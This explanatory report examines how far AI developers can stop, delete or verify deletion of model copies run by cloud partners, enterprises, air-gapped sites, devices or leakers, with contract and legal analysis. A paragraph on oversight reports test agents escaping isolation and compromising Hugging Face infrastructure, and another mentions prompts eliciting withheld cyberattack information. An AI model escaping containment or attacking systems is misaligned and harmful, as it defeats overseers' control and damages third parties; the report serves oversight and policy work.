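# Developer control over AI model copies held by cloud partners, enterprises and governments

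## What it means to stop a copy of a model

Some copies of AI models are kept on machines that don't belong to the developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers offer models through large cloud companies, install some for businesses and governments, and in some cases put smaller ones on phones and laptops. Models also occasionally leak. A developer may later want to stop one of these copies because, for example, a customer has broken the terms of use, researchers have found a dangerous flaw, or a government has ordered the model off the market. Whether the developer can stop it depends on where the copy is and who controls the machines around it.

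### Weights, inference and copies

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers, and from then on they determine how it turns an input into an output. The file does nothing while it is stored on a disk. To use it, someone loads it onto suitable chips and enters a question, and the chips multiply and add numbers using the weights to produce an answer piece by piece. This is called inference, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, defines as the process in which an AI generates outputs from a given input. A copy is any stored or running instance of the weights, including a version that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further for their own purpose. The holder of a copy is the party whose machines it is stored or running on.

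A holder can run its copy of a model without the developer's involvement. It needs only the file, software that can run it and enough chips. The copy will still work if the developer goes bankrupt or asks for the file back, much as a downloaded film still plays after the studio withdraws it from streaming. A developer can make the copy depend on it, for instance by encrypting the file or by writing software that has to check in with a server, but it must do so before handing the copy over, and a determined holder may be able to remove these controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this weakness in models whose weights anyone can download. Developers can ship filters and monitors with such a model, but anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off. A private holder with full control of its own machines could presumably do the same.

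Copying a model also takes few resources compared with training one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, puts the weights of the top openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett adds that a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out, however, that running a model at scale still takes specialised computing power, which usually sits in large centralised clusters and costs more than most actors can afford. Someone with a stolen file and a few chips could use the model, but could not serve it to millions of people without hardware that a cloud company or a government might be able to cut off.

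### Five acts that "shutdown" runs together

Shutting down a model can mean refusing service to a user, ending the licence, halting inference, deleting the weights, or proving that no copy is left. Doing one of these does not necessarily accomplish any of the others.

The most familiar way to stop a copy of a model is to refuse service. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models at the time. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems halt dangerous technologies, explains that the company had no way to sort its users by nationality. Perez also cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes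 to take Fable down. The shutdown left the weights intact, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back in service worldwide on 1 July after training a new filter against the technique that had worried the government.

A provider that runs a model on its own service can refuse users quickly and reverse the refusal easily, because they never had a copy. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that work while a model is in use, divides a provider's off-switch into four degrees: slowing down a user's requests, suspending one customer, retiring a version of the model on notice, and closing the whole platform. All four work only if requests pass through a service the provider controls, so they would not affect a company that has the model file on its own servers and no software link back to the developer.

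Ending the licence takes away a holder's legal right to use a copy but changes nothing on the holder's machines. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if it knows the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer attach the required disclosure that content came from AI. The customer must then stop using the system, and the state's Attorney General or a local government lawyer may sue if it doesn't. Perez notes that the system keeps running wherever else it is licensed. Even where the licence has been revoked, use ends only if the customer complies or a court intervenes.

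Halting inference, by contrast, is a physical matter. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's September 2026 article for Scientific American, quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation on how simple this can be at a single site: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer called doing this globally almost impossible, and the tools he described for isolating a system work only if the defenders know where it is running. A halt is also temporary, because whoever controls the machine can load the model again as long as the file remains on a disk.

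What has to stop is less obvious when the copy drives an agent, a system that acts through tools such as email or payment accounts. The model only produces text, and a separate program reads that text and carries out the action. Perez finds that stopping either one leaves the other running. If the model stops producing text, the program may still be carrying out instructions it has already received, and if someone shuts down the program, the model remains available to everyone else who calls it. Neither step reverses messages already sent or payments already made. Because the program is conventional software, whoever controls its accounts and permissions can cut them off, whatever the model writes.

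Deleting a model's weights removes the means of restarting it, at least on that machine. Official terms tend not to distinguish deletion from merely halting the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a "recall" can mean returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and a disabled system may still have its weights on disk. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a model's weights to be preserved when officials order a stop.

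Deletion is also difficult because there is rarely only one file. Barnett explains that ordinary training spreads many instances of the weights across different chips and saves numerous snapshots. A customer that receives a finished model may also make backups and fine-tuned versions, any of which would count as a surviving copy.

The remaining difficulty is proving that every copy is gone. An inspector can confirm that a particular disk is empty, but that doesn't rule out a copy on another disk somewhere else. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem", and argues that even tamper-proof records of everything done during training would not solve it, since someone could extract the weights through a side-channel attack (reading secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use). The developer itself could do this, and more easily than an outsider. Barnett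 is considering a demanding case, in which rival states must convince each other that a catastrophically dangerous model is gone. A developer recovering its files from a former business customer might accept a signed statement and an audit. Current law often requires less than that, and Perez finds nothing in the EU's AI Act that obliges anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

### Who owns the switch

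The developer may be unable to perform any of these acts, so it helps to have a name for the party that can. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, call this party an "intervention owner" in *AI Kill Switches* (2026). They describe a kill switch as something that can exist at many "intervention levels", from the chips and buildings that a system needs to the software and network connections through which it acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have technical control of the mechanism and can carry out a shutdown order. An intervention owner need not be the developer or the owner of the technology.

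At every level, the owner can act narrowly or broadly. A network operator can block one internet address or sever the connections between many, and a data centre operator can disconnect a single chip or the entire site. Broader actions disrupt more unrelated activity. Feldgoise and colleagues also argue that different incidents call for different switches. If a criminal is misusing a commercial service, blocking an address or an account may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing may require several owners to act together, so someone must first work out who they are and how to reach them.

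Perez lists more specifically who typically controls each part of a running agent. The company that provides the model controls the model and the servers it runs on. The organisation that deploys the agent controls its connections to tools, and either that organisation or a cloud company controls the server where the agent's program runs. A chip maker or a regulator would control the processors, and a utility or data centre can cut the electricity. This seems right for a developer's own service, but control changes once a copy moves elsewhere. If a bank installs a model in its own data centre, the bank runs the servers that Perez assigns to the model provider, and the developer may have no way to stop the model unless it has built one into the software.

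### Four questions to ask of any copy

Cases differ mainly in who holds the weights, who runs the machines, who controls any key or update channel, and who can see that the copy is running.

Whoever holds a model's weights can delete them or restart a stopped copy elsewhere, while whoever controls the machines can stop inference. These are often the same party, but not always. If a business rents servers from a cloud company and installs a model on them, the business holds the weights, but the cloud company can cut power to the servers. The cloud company is then an intervention owner, even if it has no right to use the model and no contract with the developer.

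Keys and update channels matter most when the developer has neither the file nor the machines. A key is the secret that unlocks encrypted weights, and an update channel is any route by which new software or a renewed permission reaches the machine. If a copy needs a key or an update channel to keep working, whoever controls that key or channel can disable the copy remotely. If it needs neither, the developer can only ask the holder to stop using it, or sue. A public authority could also have this control. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that data-centre chips could be built so that the system would not operate unless a keep-alive signal arrived from "the authorities" every minute.

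A developer may not immediately know what its models are doing, even in its own tests. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company was testing and had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. By Perez's account, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. When a copy runs in a customer's building, the developer would ordinarily see even less, because it would have only what the customer or the software reports back.

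The answers also determine the stop delay, which is the time between the decision to stop a copy and when it stops running. In June, Anthropic was removing access to its models on the day the order came. But if a developer has to persuade a holder or take it to court, the holder can keep its copy running while the dispute lasts.

The table lists the main arrangements, from closest to the developer to furthest away. Deployments can combine them. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over Claude on classified networks concerns the fourth arrangement, the air-gapped system.

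| Arrangement | Where the copy sits | What the developer's power to stop it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Servers that the developer owns or rents | How quickly the developer notices a problem and acts |
| Cloud partner | Data centres of a large cloud company, which offers the model to its own customers | Which company operates the model day to day, and what their contract allows |
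| On-premises installation | Machines that a customer owns or controls | Whether the software needs anything from the developer to keep running |
| Air-gapped system | Machines with no network connection to the outside | Who can physically reach the machines, and what the holder agrees to |
| Device | A phone or personal computer | Whether the device goes online, and who can send it updates |
| Leaked weights | Machines of anyone who has obtained the file | Whether anyone can find the copies, and who controls the hardware they need |

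## Copies run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Many businesses use a developer's model through a cloud company, often because they already rent computing there and can put everything on one bill. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell outside models this way. Customers send questions and get answers without receiving the weights, so whoever runs the service, whether the cloud partner or the developer, can stop the model. Amazon sells Anthropic's models under both arrangements. In June 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon runs, and on Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs (AWS, 2026). Anthropic can stop the model on Claude Platform by itself, but it has to ask Amazon to stop it on Bedrock.

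### From upload to answer on Bedrock

The developer has the most control before it hands over the weights, when it can decline to send them. According to older documentation quoted on AWS re:Post, Amazon's support forum, each developer had an "escrow account" for uploading its models. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* now describes a separate "model deployment account" for each developer. An AWS account is a separate part of Amazon's cloud with its own permissions, and AWS states that developers can't access the deployment accounts. Anthropic therefore can't log in to delete a model from Bedrock or check whether Amazon has deleted it.

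From then on, only Amazon can delete or move the stored file, though a developer that had encrypted the weights and kept the key would have some control over it. Amazon offers models in many regions, which are clusters of data centres in different parts of the world. It sometimes retires the same model on different dates in different regions, so each region probably has its own deployment that someone has to switch off.

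Customers reach the model through an endpoint, a web address to which their software sends requests. On Bedrock, Amazon operates the endpoint and the servers that run the model. Amazon can make every request for a model fail, but the developer has no technical means of doing so.

More parties can control who gets access. By default, AWS tries to enable a model the first time a user with the right permissions at a customer calls it. A customer's administrators can block a model for their own company, according to AWS guidance on access policies. Amazon can also suspend a customer from one model or from all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the applicable terms or doesn't answer questions about possible violations, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Amazon's checks cover the developer's own usage rules, among others. But Anthropic would apparently have to go through Amazon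 to cut off a single Bedrock customer.

Anthropic might not know which customer to cut off, either. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock generally doesn't store prompts and outputs, and customers can set retention themselves for each region. However, AWS keeps all traffic for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. Amazon's staff may review whatever its automated filters flag, but Amazon doesn't share the retained material with Anthropic. Anthropic would learn about misuse on Bedrock if Amazon reported it or if signs of it turned up elsewhere.

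### The version that Anthropic runs

On Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon checks the customer's identity, applies its access rules and sends the bill, while the models run on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. That infrastructure may not be Amazon's, since AWS warns that requests may go to Anthropic's "primary cloud", and *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says Anthropic processes customers' data outside the AWS boundary. Anthropic also sets each customer's usage limits, while Amazon sets them on Bedrock, according to AWS. The two services use separate pools of computing capacity, according to Anthropic's comparison of them, so shutting one down need not affect the other.

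Anthropic can halt inference on this service on its own. Amazon can also cut off at least the customers who come in through AWS, by refusing to authenticate them. If Anthropic is renting the machines, their owner could switch them off. A developer that runs the service itself can therefore stop the model, but the cloud company still can too.

A customer might hardly notice which version it is using, since both offer the same model and both charges appear on an Amazon bill. Many customers prefer Bedrock for privacy, because Amazon keeps their data within its own infrastructure, but that separation also prevents the developer from shutting off the model.

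### Outside models at Google and Microsoft

Google sells other companies' models through Model Garden, a catalogue within the platform it called Vertex AI until April 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Muse and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in the catalogue. Google describes one of the DeepSeek models as "fully managed", meaning that Google runs it and customers only send requests. The developer of any model managed this way would need Google's help to halt inference, much as it needs Amazon's on Bedrock. Logging may differ between developers. In June, Google updated its documentation to cover partner-specific terms and the logging of requests and responses for models such as Claude Mythos and Opus.

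Microsoft offers Claude through Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and in GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant of its subsidiary GitHub. When GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to Copilot, it left the model off for business customers until their administrators turned it on. GitHub also told these customers that Anthropic would keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run its safety filters. This suggests that Copilot's traffic passed through systems Anthropic could see. If so, Anthropic may have been able to cut it off there. On Bedrock, Amazon keeps the equivalent records for Fable 5. A developer that can see misuse on one cloud therefore may not be able to see it on another.

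### Notice periods and emergency exits

Cloud partners promise customers time to find a replacement before they retire a model. For models that Amazon has launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most models and 45 days for the rest. During this period, new customers can't start using the model. Existing customers can keep using it, but may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. When the period ends, requests fail in every region unless a customer has arranged continued access privately with the developer.

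AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives models from before that date a longer guarantee of at least 12 months on Bedrock, with at least six months' notice before they are removed. The developer may raise the price for the last few months, which gives it a way to push out the remaining customers. Amazon warns that its dates may differ from the developer's, so a model can keep running at Amazon after the developer has retired it elsewhere.

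Retirement dates can also differ between Amazon's regions. Amazon retired Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, in its main US regions on 10 September 2026. It scheduled retirement for 13 November in Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore, and 27 November in central Canada. It listed those later dates only in October, about five or six weeks ahead, so the six-month minimum doesn't seem to apply strictly to every region.

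Under Microsoft's *Generative AI models maintenance policy*, customers of Azure Databricks, a data and AI service on Microsoft's cloud, get three months' notice of a model's retirement. If they move to reserved capacity during that time, which means paying for a guaranteed amount of computing, they can keep using the model past its end-of-life date.

All of these terms are written for orderly retirements. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw would want to withdraw its model faster, and OpenAI can do so for at least one model on Bedrock, GPT-6.1 Sol. That model follows OpenAI's own retirement terms, which include exceptions for safety or compliance, and Amazon doesn't guarantee a separate minimum period for it. Other developers may have similar exceptions in private contracts with Amazon. If a developer has no such exception, Amazon could cite its promise to customers as a reason to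 keep the model running, although it seems unlikely to insist if the developer had evidence of serious danger.

Cutting off a single customer is easier under the public terms, but it can affect many users who broke no rules. In November, Google introduced labels that let companies reselling its Gemini and Veo models tell individual users apart without naming them. Google said this helps avoid enforcement against an entire cloud project when one person breaks the rules.

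### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has stronger rights over OpenAI's models than an ordinary host would. Under the agreement the companies amended in April 2026, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032", according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. The licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products will normally appear on Microsoft's cloud first.

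The amended deal also depends less on what OpenAI's technology can do. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analysis of the new terms, OpenAI must share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 regardless of technical progress. Previously, the payments were to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work.

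Suppose OpenAI decided in 2028 to withdraw a model it now considered unsafe. It could switch the model off on its own service that day, but Microsoft might still have the weights on its servers and a legal right to run them for another four years. To stop Microsoft from running the model, OpenAI would need Microsoft's agreement, an exception in the contract, or a law or court order that overrode the licence. The headline terms don't show whether the contract has such an exception. They also don't require Microsoft to keep offering a model that OpenAI has withdrawn, and Microsoft would have to consider its own reputation and legal exposure. I expect Microsoft would cooperate in a clear emergency. A dispute over a risky but very profitable model would be harder to predict.

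### How Fable 5 came down from several clouds

The US government's June order against Fable 5 also took the model off several clouds at once, and Amazon, which runs one of those clouds, had helped to bring the order about. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised concerns with senior officials the day before the order, according to media reports summarised by Fortune (2026). Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. It is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to run these tests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tested the same technique and found that less capable models could identify the same software flaws.

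Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Amazon posted a notice at 9:26pm, according to the outage tracker Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Amazon wrote that "Anthropic has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. Amazon carried out Anthropic's request, as one would expect from the way Bedrock works.

Anthropic's own service seems to have taken slightly longer. Willison (2026), a software developer, had a script sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. It got an answer just before 9:58pm and an error at 9:59pm. Amazon may have posted its notice before or after its own requests began to fail, so these times don't prove that Amazon was faster. They suggest that the technical step was quick and that most of the four and a half hours went on other work, such as figuring out what the order required and contacting partners.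 They are also hard to reconcile with the 90-minute deadline that Axios reported, unless the 90 minutes began well after the letter arrived.

GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day. Google's release notes record the model's arrival on 9 June but not its suspension, so the timing there is less clear. Anthropic later promised to re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which implies that all three had lost it.

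Companies that relied on someone else's copy of the model could not keep it running. GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, offered Fable 5 in its chat assistant by passing requests to a copy it did not control. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that users got errors until GitLab removed the model from the service.

Fable 5 had been on Bedrock for three days when it was withdrawn under a government order. Bedrock's terms promised customers at least 12 months of availability, but this evidently didn't delay the withdrawal. It is less certain that a partner would respond the same way to a developer acting alone, particularly if the partner disagreed with the developer. In this case, Amazon itself had raised the concern, and everyone involved had a strong legal reason to comply.

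Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, and GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day, which suggests that little had been deleted.

### A decision to stop at 09:00

A developer might decide, without a government order, to stop a model everywhere when it offers that model on its own service and through Amazon Bedrock, Google and Microsoft. Its engineers can start refusing requests on its own service within minutes. Meanwhile, someone has to contact the three cloud companies, reach people with the authority to withdraw the model, and persuade them that the request is genuine.

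| Where the model runs | What the developer can stop itself | What needs the partner | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own service, including any version it runs for a cloud's customers | All inference | Nothing, if the developer controls the servers | The developer's stored weights and backups |
| Amazon Bedrock | Only the supply of new versions | Blocking the model in every region | Weights in Amazon's deployment accounts, reserved capacity, fine-tuned versions, backups |
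| Google | Only the supply of new versions, if Google runs the model | Blocking the model on Google's endpoints | Google's stored weights and backups, and any customer versions |
| Microsoft | Any traffic that passes through the developer's own systems | Removing the model from Foundry and Copilot, and halting any copy Microsoft runs | Microsoft's stored weights and backups, and its licence if the developer is OpenAI |

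If everything took as long as it did in June, Amazon would post its notice at about 13:05 and the developer's own service would stop at about 13:40. Agreeing a procedure with partners beforehand could probably make the process much faster. If a partner wanted its lawyers to review the contract first, the process could take much longer, and customers would keep using the model in the meantime.

The developer's request also needs to be precise. A request to block the ordinary endpoint might miss customers with reserved capacity, who may have their own endpoints, and Amazon's separate regions for government customers. The June wording, "all users in all regions", is a good start, but it doesn't mention versions that customers have fine-tuned.

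When a customer fine-tunes a model on Bedrock, AWS creates a private copy for that customer. Amazon stores and manages the copy, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, so the customer doesn't receive the file. An older article on AWS's community site places the fine-tuned file in the original model's deployment account, which the developer can't enter. Customers can also share their versions with other AWS accounts, as AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to share models* explains. In an ordinary retirement, Amazon lets customers keep using their fine-tuned versions and set up new deployments of them during the notice period. In an emergency, it would have to find and block all of these versions too. Amazon is well placed to do this because the versions are on its own systems, whereas the developer may not know how many exist.

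Blocking access was enough for Anthropic in June because it wanted its models back in service as soon as possible. A developer that wanted to remove a model permanently would also have to ask Amazon, Google and Microsoft to delete the weights, every fine-tuned version and any backups.

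## Enterprise installations and the contract right to switch them off

Some businesses won't send their data to an outside cloud service, because a regulator forbids it or the data is too sensitive. Developers sell them models to run on their own premises instead. With no cloud partner to ask for help, the developer has to rely on what it built into the software and what the customer agreed to in the contract.

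### How the models reach the customer

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, gives customers a licence key and a list of files to download, according to its *Private Deployment*. The files are containers, which package a model with the software that runs it. According to Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments*, the customer's engineers use the key to fetch a container from an online registry. They can then copy it anywhere, including onto an air-gapped system. Cohere could cancel the key to prevent further downloads, but the guide doesn't describe any later check that would stop a copy the customer already has.

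Mistral AI, a French developer, sells models that customers can run on their own machines, both directly and through resellers. Some subscriptions give the customer access to the weights. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) require these customers to protect the weights at least as carefully as their own secrets and to report any unauthorised access immediately. Mistral also watermarks each model it supplies this way so that it can trace copies. This could help it identify which customer leaked a model, but Mistral acknowledges in the terms that the watermark gives it no access to the copy.

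Google keeps more control. It offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs in the customer's own building. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025, while a version with a network connection was still in preview. The customer may own the hardware, since Shirodkar (2025), who runs the product at Google, announced that customers could buy the necessary NVIDIA systems through Google or from another supplier.

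However, Google doesn't license Gemini to these customers. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* make the model available only in installations that Google operates, and allow customers to send it requests but not to download any part of it. Google's operators could presumably halt the model without a remote connection if they could reach the machines. But the customer controls the building, and Google relies on the customer to restrict who can copy the files and to delete them when the contract ends.

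### The parts of a shut-off clause

If an insurer installs a model to process claims and the developer wants a contractual right to disable it remotely, the two sides would have to agree on when the developer may act, how much warning it must give, how the switch works, who pays for an outage, and how the insurer shows that it has deleted the model. The three companies' published terms address most of these points but describe the switch only vaguely.

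| Term | Mistral AI | Cohere | Google Cloud, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Breach, unpaid fees, a legal requirement, or possible harm to anyone | Breach of the use restrictions, or unauthorised or illegal use | Breach of security duties, or suspected reverse engineering or competing use |
| Time to fix a breach before termination | 30 days | 14 days | None if the customer breaches its security duties |
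| Deletion after termination | Within 7 days, with a certificate | Within 5 days, with a certificate if Cohere asks | Required, with no stated deadline |
| Limit on what the developer owes | Usually the last 12 months' fees | The last 12 months' fees | Set in the customer's main agreement |

A developer worried about safety would want broad grounds for suspension. Mistral AI may suspend a customer whose continued use "could cause risk or harm to Mistral AI, our users, or anyone else", which would cover a newly discovered flaw in the model even if the customer had done nothing wrong. The insurer's lawyers would probably object that almost any use of a model carries some risk, and ask for a higher threshold, such as a serious and specific danger. They might also want to remove unpaid fees from the list of grounds. Cohere's right to suspend mostly depends on misconduct by the customer, so it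 might not cover a flaw in the model, but Cohere's licence is "revocable", which may give the company another way to act.

Notice gives the customer time to move to another system, correct a breach or dispute the facts. It also gives a dishonest customer time to hide a copy. Mistral and Cohere don't promise any notice before a suspension, and the periods in the table apply only when they terminate the contract for breach. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) let OpenAI end the licence for software it supplies for customers' own systems by written notice alone. Customers may use that software only with OpenAI's online services, so OpenAI can also refuse the connection, which a developer that has handed over a complete, working model can't do.

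Whether a developer can actually stop the model depends mostly on the mechanism, which the published terms describe in the least detail. Mistral reserves the right to suspend "access", but states in the same document that it has no access to the infrastructure where the model runs. Suspending a model on the insurer's own servers would therefore amount to telling the insurer to stop using it. Cohere also reserves the right to include "measures designed to verify or prevent unauthorized or illegal use" in its products. This wording might permit a remote switch, or a licence that expires unless Cohere renews it, but it doesn't mention either. The insurer would want to know exactly which measures the software contained, who at Cohere could trigger them, and what would happen to the insurer's data.

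Cohere and Mistral both exclude liability for lost profits and limit other claims to roughly what the customer paid in the previous year. If an insurer paid Cohere $500,000 a year and lost $20 million after a mistaken shutdown, it could recover at most $500,000 under the published terms. Mistral's limit has exceptions, including one for breaches of the section that grants the licence, so a customer might argue that the limit doesn't cover a wrongful shutdown. A developer liable for the full $20 million might hesitate to shut a model down in a real emergency, but if mistakes cost it almost nothing, it has less reason to check its facts first.

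The last part is proof of deletion, which has to cover versions the customer has changed. Mistral's and Google's terms both explicitly include customised models. But Google has also agreed not to access models a customer has fine-tuned, even after the contract ends, so it may have to rely on the customer's statement that it has deleted them. A customer might reasonably object to deadlines of five or seven days, since removing a model from every backup in that time could be difficult.

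### What changes when the licence ends

Revoking the licence doesn't stop the installed model from running, but it makes continued use a breach of contract and possibly an infringement of copyright. Copyright protects the ordinary software that comes with the weights, but whether it protects the weights themselves is unsettled, because an automated process sets the numbers. The duty of confidentiality may therefore matter more. Mistral AI calls its weights "highly confidential" and sets no limit on what a customer might owe for using them outside the licence. Most established companies would probably stop using the model after a revocation rather than risk a lawsuit.

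A customer that wanted to delay could do so for weeks. Suppose the insurer bought its model through a reseller, and Mistral notified it of a serious breach on 1 March. The insurer would have until 31 March to fix the breach, and its deletion certificate would be due on 7 April. If Mistral then asked for an audit, it would have to give 30 business days' notice, so the auditor would arrive around 19 May, 11 weeks after the breach notice. For customers that deal with Mistral directly, Mistral AI (2026) sets the notice period at 10 business days. Under Cohere's terms, the same steps would take about a month. Either company could suspend the insurer sooner if it had grounds, but that wouldn't stop the model from running.

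An audit lets someone other than the customer look for copies. Mistral's auditors may enter the customer's premises and examine its computer systems, and Mistral can order the destruction of any unauthorised copies they find. Mistral may audit a customer only once a year, and no later than a year after the contract ends. The auditors could easily miss a copy on a system that nobody told them about. Both developers can also require usage reports, but the customer prepares these itself.

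A deletion certificate is the customer's signed statement that it has deleted its copy of the model. The certificate doesn't prove the deletion, but if it turns out to be false, the developer has a much stronger case in court. An employee asked to sign a false certificate may also refuse.

A developer can ask a court to make a customer stop using a model. A judge can order this before a full trial, within days if the case is urgent, and can punish the customer for disobeying. Under Cohere's licence, lawsuits normally go to the courts in Toronto, but the company can seek an order in any appropriate jurisdiction to protect its intellectual property or confidential information. The developer would first have to persuade the judge, though, and the order would achieve little if the court could not enforce it against the customer.

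### Vendors that disabled software themselves

Vendors have sometimes disabled a customer's software without going to court first, which lawyers call electronic self-help. The best-known case, in 1990, involved Logisticon, a small Silicon Valley company that supplied warehouse software to the cosmetics company Revlon. The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990) reports that Revlon complained the software had never worked properly. On 9 October, Revlon told Logisticon that it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would withhold further payments until Logisticon fixed the bugs. In the early hours of 16 October, Logisticon connected to Revlon's computers by telephone and disabled the software.

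Revlon's distribution centres in Phoenix and in Edison, New Jersey, stopped working, and the company sent hundreds of workers home. Logisticon's president faxed Revlon a letter saying he had been "forced into using the only leverage available". He offered to restore the software within hours once the two companies agreed on payment. Logisticon restored it on 19 October, under what its president called some pressure, and Revlon sued three days later.

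The harm was far larger than the debt. Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* put the disputed bill at $180,000 and reported Revlon's claim that the warehouses had been unable to ship as much as $60 million in goods. *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (Gitter, 1993) gives a lower figure for delayed deliveries, $20 million, which is still more than 100 times the bill. The companies settled out of court on undisclosed terms, so no judge decided whether Logisticon had acted lawfully.

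The following year, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota did rule on a similar dispute, in *American Computer v. Jack Farrell Implement Co* (1991). Two farm-equipment dealers had leased hardware from American Computer Trust Leasing and licensed software from an affiliated company, Automatic Data Processing, according to Quimbee's *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co*. The leasing company sued the dealers for missed payments. The dealers replied that the hardware hadn't worked properly and brought claims of their own, including over the remote deactivation of their software.

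The court granted summary judgment against the dealers, deciding the case without a trial. As Gitter explains, it found that the contract authorised the vendor to enter the system and deactivate the software because the dealers' failure to pay had triggered a cancellation clause. The ruling helps a developer whose contract clearly allows it to disable the software, but it came from a single trial court and doesn't bind other courts.

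Vendors have also relied on the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most US state commercial law. The code lets a lender with a security interest in goods repossess them after a default without going to court, as long as it doesn't breach the peace. Gitter notes that courts have tolerated a fair amount of trickery, and cites a nineteenth-century case in which creditors took back a piano by posing as piano tuners. Disabling software remotely is unlikely to cause violence, so Gitter thinks an objection based on breach of the peace would probably fail. Gitter still argues for allowing self-help only in limited circumstances, partly because disabling software can do far more damage to a business that depends on its computers than repossessing a piano would.

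Customers have a better argument under computer-misuse law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Gitter suggests that a customer could claim it gave the vendor access only to develop and test the software. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2021, when it held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people don't exceed their access merely by using it for an improper purpose. However, the Act also makes it a crime to send a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, and making a program unavailable can count as damage. A developer would therefore want its customer's explicit consent to the shutdown itself, not just to maintenance or updates.

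Some US lawmakers tried to write rules for that consent. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a 1999 model law that only Virginia and Maryland adopted, covered electronic self-help in section 816. The law firm Wiggin and Dana says the subject was a major point of contention during drafting. In 2000, the drafters prohibited self-help in mass-market transactions such as off-the-shelf software sales. They removed the option from the model law altogether in 2002, but Virginia kept the earlier version, and *§ 59.1-508.16. Limitations on electronic self-help* was still in the Code of Virginia in August 2026.

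Under the Code of Virginia, a business customer must agree separately to a term allowing self-help, so a signature at the end of a long contract isn't enough. The original model law also required 15 days' notice and barred self-help if the vendor had reason to know that it would seriously harm public health or safety. These rules seem reasonable for a billing dispute, but a developer that found a dangerous flaw would not want to wait 15 days.

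A separate section of the Code of Virginia, *§ 59.1-506.5. Electronic regulation of performance*, treats automatic limits differently. A vendor can't use them to punish a breach, but a limit that takes effect regardless of any breach doesn't count as self-help. Software that stops on an agreed date therefore faces fewer restrictions than software that the vendor disables during a dispute. These rules may not apply to the models described here, because Ontario law governs Cohere's licence and French law governs Mistral's terms, except for US customers, whose terms are under Californian law.

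### The case for agreeing to a switch, and against it

The best argument for a contractual switch is speed. Logisticon needed only a phone call to stop two warehouses, whereas Mistral might wait 11 weeks just to inspect a customer's machines. Speed matters most when a flaw endangers people outside the contract, who can't negotiate with either company. A careful customer might also welcome a switch if a model began causing damage overnight, when nobody on site was watching.

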